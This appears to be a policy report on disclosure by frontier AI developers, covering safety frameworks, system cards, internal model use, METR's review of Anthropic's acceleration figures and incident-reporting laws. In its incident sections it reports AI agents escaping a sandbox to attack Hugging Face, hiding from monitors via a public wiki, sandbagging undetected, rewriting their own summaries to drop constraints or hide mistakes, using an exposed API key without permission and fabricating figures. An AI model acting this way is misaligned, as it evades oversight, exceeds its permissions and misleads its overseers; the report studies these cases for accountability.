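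Naming the decision-maker is hard because many frameworks don't specify one. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and a board committee can reverse their decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit asks outside experts to grade AI companies, recommends ending the leaders' power to override the group. The index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release independently of the executives. If leaders overrule their safety advisers, the company should say so publicly, since this takes one sentence and gives attackers nothing useful.

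Companies should also disclose when they have used weaker safeguards because of what a competitor did. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy both had clauses that allowed this if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause may sometimes be reasonable, since one company's caution achieves less if the same ability is available elsewhere. But if every company uses one, standards fall across the industry, and readers can't learn why from any single report.

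This kind of explanation has become more important as companies have dropped firm promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, giving as its main reason that the overall risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Without a fixed rule, readers cannot predict a company's decision from its test results, so they have to rely on the company's account of each decision.

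Developers should also disclose decisions to delay or withhold a model. A model that never comes out has no release report, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's thresholds have ever stopped a release.

### How the published frameworks score

A report on one model relies on the company's framework for its thresholds and procedures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them against set limits, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

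The table gives the results for five of the companies. The last column is the grade for safety frameworks in the 2026 index.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | C |
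| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | D |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | |
| Best practice of all 12 combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The study's summary gives this score as 51%, but its detailed results average 54%. Companies' frameworks together therefore already contain about half of what a demanding risk manager would ask for, and the typical company has adopted about a third of that half.

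The companies are weakest in areas that a test report depends on. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Five said nothing about whether their elicitation matched what real attackers could do. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they would test. All scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

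These scores measure what companies promise, and their conduct can be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. A draft of that framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out, and Grok 4 exceeded them in cybersecurity tests. The scale is deliberately demanding because it holds a young industry to standards that others took decades to develop, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean it is a third of the way to being safe. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

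Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so their results do not cover the 2026 rewrite. The 2026 index covers the rewrite because it used evidence up to 3 June. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, so its grades are a poor guide to whether a company has improved since the SaferAI study. The criticisms are similar, though. Several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published no framework, got an F.

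### How recent model reports measure up

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report supplied some or all of the required information, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by adopting one another's practices. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

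Two reports from September 2026 do better on several points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is clear about danger and thresholds. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The card identifies the version behind each result. It also reports an unflattering incident in which an external tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it.

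Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It is good that the company published a change for the worse. But without numbers, readers cannot tell how much the estimate rose, or whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described how the company assessed the model and which risks remained, so outsiders had some warning. The system card gives confidence intervals for its tests with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of those prompts came from an automated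 attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection.

The card has a dated list of changes, which more companies should copy. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting, so people who read the card on the first day missed the fuller warning. On 22 September it corrected its scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version that more people are likely to read, states that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in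 a simulation. It does not mention that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

The LessWrong essay *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the system card's claims about what Astra can't do go beyond the evidence. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of steganography (hiding secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text) and inferred that the model can probably evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The criticism seems fair, because failing to find hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none. The critic could make it only because OpenAI had published both the observation and the conclusion it drew.

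Neither company's opening summary names the people who approved the release or mentions whether anyone objected.

### The case for publishing

Bommasani and colleagues propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy draws on companies' expertise, because they know their own technology best, but also gives others the means to check their claims. They found that the industry had no settled norms of transparency and that outsiders knew particularly little about how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. They recommend that companies publish this information to standards set by policymakers, which they argue would make companies more accountable, help customers choose between them and give the public better grounds for trust. They did not endorse any particular bill.

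McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases show why people should not take a company's word for its own safety, but they are weaker evidence for requiring companies to publish reports, because a company that falsifies its data can publish a false report. That is why Bommasani and colleagues pair publication with legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models.

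The science of testing AI models is young, and even honest companies make mistakes, as OpenAI did with its health test. When a company publishes its methods, other researchers can find the errors and improve the tests.

### Objections

One objection to publishing tests is that companies can game them. Later models may learn the answers to public questions during training, and a company has a reason to train for a score it knows people are watching. The simplest remedy is to publish the method and an example question and keep the rest private. Companies would still be tempted to aim for a result just below a published threshold. Outside testers with their own questions are the best protection against that, which is one reason a report should describe their role in detail.

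Another objection is that detailed reports help attackers. A list of working jailbreaks would help them, and so might an account of exactly where a model is good at work with pathogens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. They black out the pathogen and the genetic changes in their sample test question but show the structure of the task, so readers can still judge how hard it is. Most of what a usable report needs, such as the date on which a company set its threshold or how its safety committee voted, would not help an attacker.

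The objection that reports will become formulaic is harder to answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard summaries of test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as if it were proof of good testing. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report could meet their standard even if the tests it describes were badly flawed. They tried to limit the problem by asking specific questions. A company can describe how it developed a test in generalities, but it is harder to be vague about what experience the test's question-writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answers.

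A fixed list also makes omissions easier to see. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and few readers would notice a missing fact unless they knew to look for it. If every company had to fill in a line for objections to the release, readers would at least notice if it was left blank.

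## What should be disclosed about models used only inside the company?

A model that a company uses only internally never triggers the report due at release, however capable it is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) suggests three reasons Anthropic may have held back one model: it may suit only internal tasks, it may be too dangerous to release, or its release might help competitors catch up. If companies hold models back because they are dangerous, rules tied to release don't cover the models that most need a report.

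An internal model can also affect later models, because companies use internal models to write code, generate training data and test other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a misaligned model used this way could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in software or poison the training data of its successors.

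### How long a model can stay out of sight

No law limits how long a company may use a model internally before disclosing it. The public learned about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only because its agents broke into another company.

Anthropic's recent models give a better idea of the usual delay. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, and all three were still unreleased on 5 November. Anthropic described Model 2 in a voluntary August report that covered events only up to 15 July. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5.

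Outsiders who look only at released models can misjudge how fast the technology is moving. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model estimated that progress had sped up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included unreleased models. A sceptic counting only public models could still argue that progress had made one big jump and otherwise kept the same pace.

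### What the existing duties cover

California's SB 53 covers internal use mainly by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. These are usually due every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Legislators dropped that requirement, along with independent audits, to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final text, only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about safety incidents every year, but it has no such duty for the internal-use summaries, so Californians may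 never learn how many companies filed one.

Some of this information should stay secret, but the date of an assessment, the models it covered and its overall conclusion would be of little use to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could publish redacted versions of their quarterly summaries, which would take little extra work because the summaries already exist.

New York and Illinois have copied the confidential summary. The public frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But a company can meet this duty without promising much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use.

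The EU's code of practice is more specific, requiring a model report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market. Companies must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so the AI Office might hear about an internal model that had caused harm, but probably not about one that had just become very capable.

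### Fifteen questions for the company

Neither California nor the EU sets out in any detail what a company should disclose about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions in four categories. The table shortens the questions and gives the benefit, risk and remedy that the researchers see in each category.

| | Questions | Benefit | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the model related to public ones? How does it score on public tests of AI research skills? What share of the computing power for running models internally does it use? Where is it well ahead of public models? | Outsiders can see how fast progress is and which dangers to expect | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up; testing takes effort | Tell regulators first and publish later; give summary figures; test at major updates or every 90 days |
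| Usage | What tasks does it do? How long does it work without human direction? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Outsiders can judge how much damage a mistake could do | Competitors learn working methods; the company attracts criticism | Publish a general summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | What safeguards apply? How has the company tried to defeat them? How does the model score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor it? | Outsiders get evidence that the safeguards work, and experts can find weaknesses | Attackers learn the weak points; poor results embarrass the company | Redact public accounts; send the details through secure channels |
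| Governance | Which uses are banned? What rules and reporting channels do staff have? Which behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How does it review its rules? Who has access? | Outsiders can judge whether anyone is in control | Poor answers embarrass the company, which may stop looking for problems; others may use its weak rules to excuse their own | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

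The remedies are a short account for the public and a fuller one for regulators or independent evaluators. This works well for safeguards. The researchers distinguish how a company trains a model to behave, which it can usually explain without helping an attacker, from the details of a particular monitor, which might show how to avoid it. Sharing more with regulators works less well when the information could embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from being alarmed by what it reads, though disclosure is sometimes meant to cause that alarm.

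Information about capabilities is the hardest to share safely. Suppose a company reports that its newest model handled 20% of its internal computing for running models in March and 70% in June. A regulator would learn that the company had come to depend on the new model, but a competitor might respond by speeding up its own development. Reporting percentages instead of totals hides how much computing the company uses, but still reveals its growing reliance on the model.

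If companies will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, in which areas its internal models are well ahead of public ones, what safeguards apply, and how much of the training process human experts review. They chose these because companies already publish or file some of the answers. The question about human review is the most original. If AI agents propose 10,000 changes a month to a company's training software and people review 40% of them, the other 6,000 get only automatic checks or none. Because a low figure would look bad, the researchers accept that companies may prefer to give it only to regulators.

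The four questions would not have exposed the main weakness at OpenAI before July, because the company could have truthfully described its monitors without mentioning that they did not cover these tests. Regulators also need to ask which internal activities the company does not monitor, and how often it has seen the behaviours it watches for. Charnock and colleagues see value in disclosing recent incidents, but their 15 questions do not cover them.

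They would prefer a separate report on internal use to a chapter in a model's release documents, because much internal work isn't tied to a particular release. A company would publish it every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The early trigger matters because a company moving as fast as Anthropic, which finished three models in roughly four months, could train a model and put it to work between two quarterly reports. And if progress is now twice as fast, 90 days brings as much change as six months used to.

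Deciding what counts as a significant change is difficult. Charnock and colleagues point to a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a company should report again whenever something undermines its safety case, its evidence-based argument that the model is safe to use. If little has changed, a short confirmation would do. The company would still have to notice changes on its own, and it might rush its reports if it had to write them often.

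### What counts as internal use?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, covers more ground in less detail. It deals mainly with the dangers that a company loses control of a misaligned model doing its AI research, and that a small group uses powerful models to gain power without anyone outside noticing. Besides disclosure, it proposes rules on who may use a model and for what, and bodies to oversee that use. Charnock and colleagues address the narrower question of what the company should write down.

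The two groups also disagree about which models count. Apollo defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the company that develops it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks", which shape the company's AI research, development or core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They argue that the important factors are how much freedom the model has inside the company and who checks its work. Under Apollo's definition, a model that rewrites a company's training software would no longer count once customers got access, even if its work inside the company had not changed.

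That is a good argument for the broader definition, but the definition may leave out models that are being tested, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were. Charnock and colleagues count running evaluations as a privileged task, but it is less clear that they count being evaluated. Apollo's wording would more easily cover OpenAI's research model. A reporting rule should probably cover every unreleased model the company runs as an agent and every released model that does privileged work.

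### Anthropic's August figure

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which the company's models improve. A faster pace leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company reached the threshold, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

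Anthropic publishes far more about its internal use of models than the law requires. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring internal use, restricting what agents can reach and reviewing models before staff get them. But METR has twice found the company's evidence on the speed of its research unsatisfactory. In May, METR (2026) found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Much of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

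In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. It gave METR a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

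"Less than a factor of 2" was true of the estimate, 1.97, but readers would take it to mean that the company was comfortably below its threshold. If the true figure were equally likely to be above or below 1.97, with a typical error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that it exceeded 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

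METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The understatement mattered because anyone deciding whether Anthropic should already have its extra precautions in place needed to know how close that judgment was.

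### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and METR did not try out the unreleased models.

The evaluators estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, but were very uncertain about that share. Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive,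 but METR gave this little weight because a researcher who prepares experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but its agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could share its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted material.

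Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was studying. Charnock and colleagues saw the same danger in disclosures about capabilities. The danger is serious, but the argument was also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

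Because of the redactions, outsiders are mostly arguing about the weaker part of the case. The main public evidence is a combined score from many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Adjusting for that, he estimates that the rate rose by a factor of about 1.4. His objection to the test scores is reasonable, but the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that they were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. Readers cannot settle the dispute without the redacted evidence.

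A regulator could read all 100 pages without publishing them. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. California's confidential channel would suit such a document, but SB 53 entitles the state only to a summary of the company's own risk assessments. Anthropic has since agreed to narrower redactions in a separate arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can now work inside the company and publish without prior approval. Anthropic may still remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design.

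### Crossing the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the documentation for Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, is dated the day before the announcement. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a customer who read only the documentation would have missed the more important statement.

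The announcement came in an investor filing for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. No AI law required the company to publish it, and a developer that stayed private could have reached the same conclusion and told only its regulators, or no one. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not say at the time what it would do differently. A company that crosses one of its own thresholds should have to publish the date, a summary of its evidence and a list of the promised precautions that are already working. Publishing this information would not show competitors how to go faster.

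## Which incidents and near misses should be reported, and how fast?

Companies can't choose when incidents happen, as they can when publishing risk reports, so the rules must settle in advance what counts as an incident, what starts the reporting period and how long that period lasts. New York's legislators fought to cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. But in the two best-known cases of 2026, the definition of an incident mattered much more than the deadline.

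### What counts

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
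- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Apart from deception, every category requires that someone has already been harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, its developer would not have to tell any of the three states until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that theft of a model or loss of control over it should be reportable whether or not it does damage. They also point out that even without a reporting law, officials would hear about an event that killed more than 50 people. California's whistleblower law defines the same term slightly more broadly and also counts theft of weights that causes property damage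 (FindLaw).

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the federal AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would require developers to report models' behaviour and abilities as well as harm (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). This includes attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. Developers would also have to report theft of weights, credible attempts at theft, and abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

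A developer would also have to report evidence that a model could greatly speed up AI research, but only if the model showed this ability "when unprompted". This condition is odd because most models that now speed up research do so when staff ask them to. Read literally, it might exclude the kind of acceleration that led Anthropic to announce that it had crossed its threshold.

The bill would apply only to models above thresholds that the Commerce Department would have to set within 180 days of enactment. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

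The EU's code of practice falls between the two approaches. A company that signs it must report "serious incidents". These mostly involve harm, but the harm can be much smaller than a catastrophe, and a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured.

### How long a company has

| Rules | Who receives the report | Longest deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
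| New York, from 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
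| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Commerce Department | 7 days | Sooner for an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, with the period left to the department |

The EU gives companies more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because a cyberattack or a power grid failure can spread while officials wait.

What starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days start when a company discovers a critical safety incident, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) takes to mean that an incident has definitely happened. New York's 72 hours also start when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. Suppose a company has good reason on 1 March to believe that a model has deceived its monitors in a reportable way, and confirms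 it on 1 April. The New York report would be due on 4 March and the California one on 16 April.

Under Moran's bill, the reporting period would begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report of imminent or continuing danger, and 30 days for any other report.

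A report to California needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU code requires far more. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

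### The Hugging Face attack under each set of rules

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No one had been killed or injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

Commentators disagree about which words in California's AI law exclude the OpenAI incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, and their reading seems closer to the text. The exception is for a test designed to bring out "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. In July they were also unsure whether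 the agents had deceived OpenAI, but OpenAI's August report removed much of that doubt by describing agents trying to disguise what they were doing.

The hardest requirement to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The agents' conduct fit these categories but was too small in scale. A report would have been due only if the attack showed that a catastrophe, as the statute defines it, had become materially more likely. Arguably, 700 agents joining an attack on a real company did show this, but the developer judges first, and OpenAI regarded the incident as an outlier. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines, but those would not have started either.

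In Europe, the code requires developers to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks, even if no one is injured. The code's glossary doesn't define "serious", but an attack that reached a company's production systems and its users' credentials is a strong candidate. The duty applies "along the entire model lifecycle", so it would be hard to argue that it excludes a test of an unreleased model. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

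Moran's bill would have revealed the problem much earlier, if it had been law and had covered these models. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. That fits the bill's wording, "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges", so a report would have been due around 2 June. Congress would have heard by early July, about a week before the attack. Reports on the discoveries of 27 June and 5 July would have been due by 4 July and 12 July, and the attack was already under way by the second date.

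The bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to bring it out, but the agents seen in May were in a training run. The bill does not settle the harder question of whether a company "knows" something when only one team knows it.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, faster than any of these deadlines would have required. A shorter deadline would have changed nothing, because the important delay came earlier, while the warning signs did not count as incidents.

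### The wiki incident

The agents that wrote on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in spring 2026 are a harder case because they caused so little damage. They used the site as a message board for about two months. Nolan reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The Nightingale Collective, whose researchers reconstructed these events, concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the agents and shut them down.

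The public heard about it only in September, from Reuters and the Nightingale researchers. OpenAI then called it a case of misalignment similar to others the company had disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such events.

The wiki incident fits none of the main legal categories in the United States. All 50 states require companies to disclose certain leaks of personal data, but the agents wrote on a public site and apparently took nothing. Federal securities rules give a company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident that is material to investors, according to CNA, but they apply only to public companies, and OpenAI was private. The incident also involved no injury or theft of weights, which the state AI laws cover. Those laws' deception category comes closest, because the agents exchanged advice on hiding from human monitors, but 15,000 edits to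 a little-used hobby site are weak evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely.

The incident doesn't fit neatly into Europe's reporting rules either. Anyone could edit the wiki, so it is doubtful that the agents breached its security, and the damage was mostly the moderators' lost time. It could count as a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not, but companies have to report near misses only as background to a serious incident.

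OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki anyway. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it had received the report. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, the European rules gave the Commission information that nobody in the United States had. Otherwise, the journalists deserve the credit. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that the company had refused to answer.

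Moran's bill would cover the wiki incident, because it includes attempts to evade human oversight whether or not anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest reporting events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or that show a failure of safety or security. The wiki incident qualifies as an unexpected event and probably as a safety failure. Because this test requires companies to guess what officials already know, Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator revise the list so that companies could stop reporting kinds of events that everyone already understands.

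### OpenAI's own rules

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary reporting system in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish. No outsider has a say, although OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other companies, researchers and regulators, and to propose a way to report incidents to the US government.

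OpenAI puts each case into one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, such as those that affect other organisations, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been in this last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

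The track without a deadline makes some sense, because a complex case takes time to understand. But a company could publish a short notice at once and the full account later, as OpenAI did in July and August. Setting a target for the short notice would add little burden.

OpenAI published its first six reports the same day, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them. Two involved the summaries that a model writes for itself so that it can continue a long task. An unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore its usual constraints, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol changed summaries to cover up mistakes. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. A different model uploaded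 its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source.

The last two cases resemble the wiki incident. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, a group of agents that had been told to use only local files shared them through a public website. OpenAI warned that six individual cases do not show how common such behaviour is.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered the summary problems on 9 August and 9 July, and the API key and citation cases on 25 May. The newest case became public 38 days after its discovery, and the two from May after 114 days. If OpenAI had met the slower of the new targets, 12 business days after discovery, the API key case would have been public by about 10 June. A month later, the attack on Hugging Face began with login credentials exposed in much the same way, and a report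 on the earlier case might have led the company to search for them.

### Proposals for wider rules

In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, had asked California to widen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording covers the Hugging Face attack and little else. It would probably not cover the wiki, which was public and held no confidential information. OpenAI also asked for a duty to monitor, not a duty to report what the monitors find.

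GovAI's brief has seven recommendations. The table pairs each one with a gap that the two OpenAI incidents exposed.

| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | No US rule required a report when agents reached the internet in May |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The May activity began in a training run and the July attack in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose its outside investigators and limited what they could examine |
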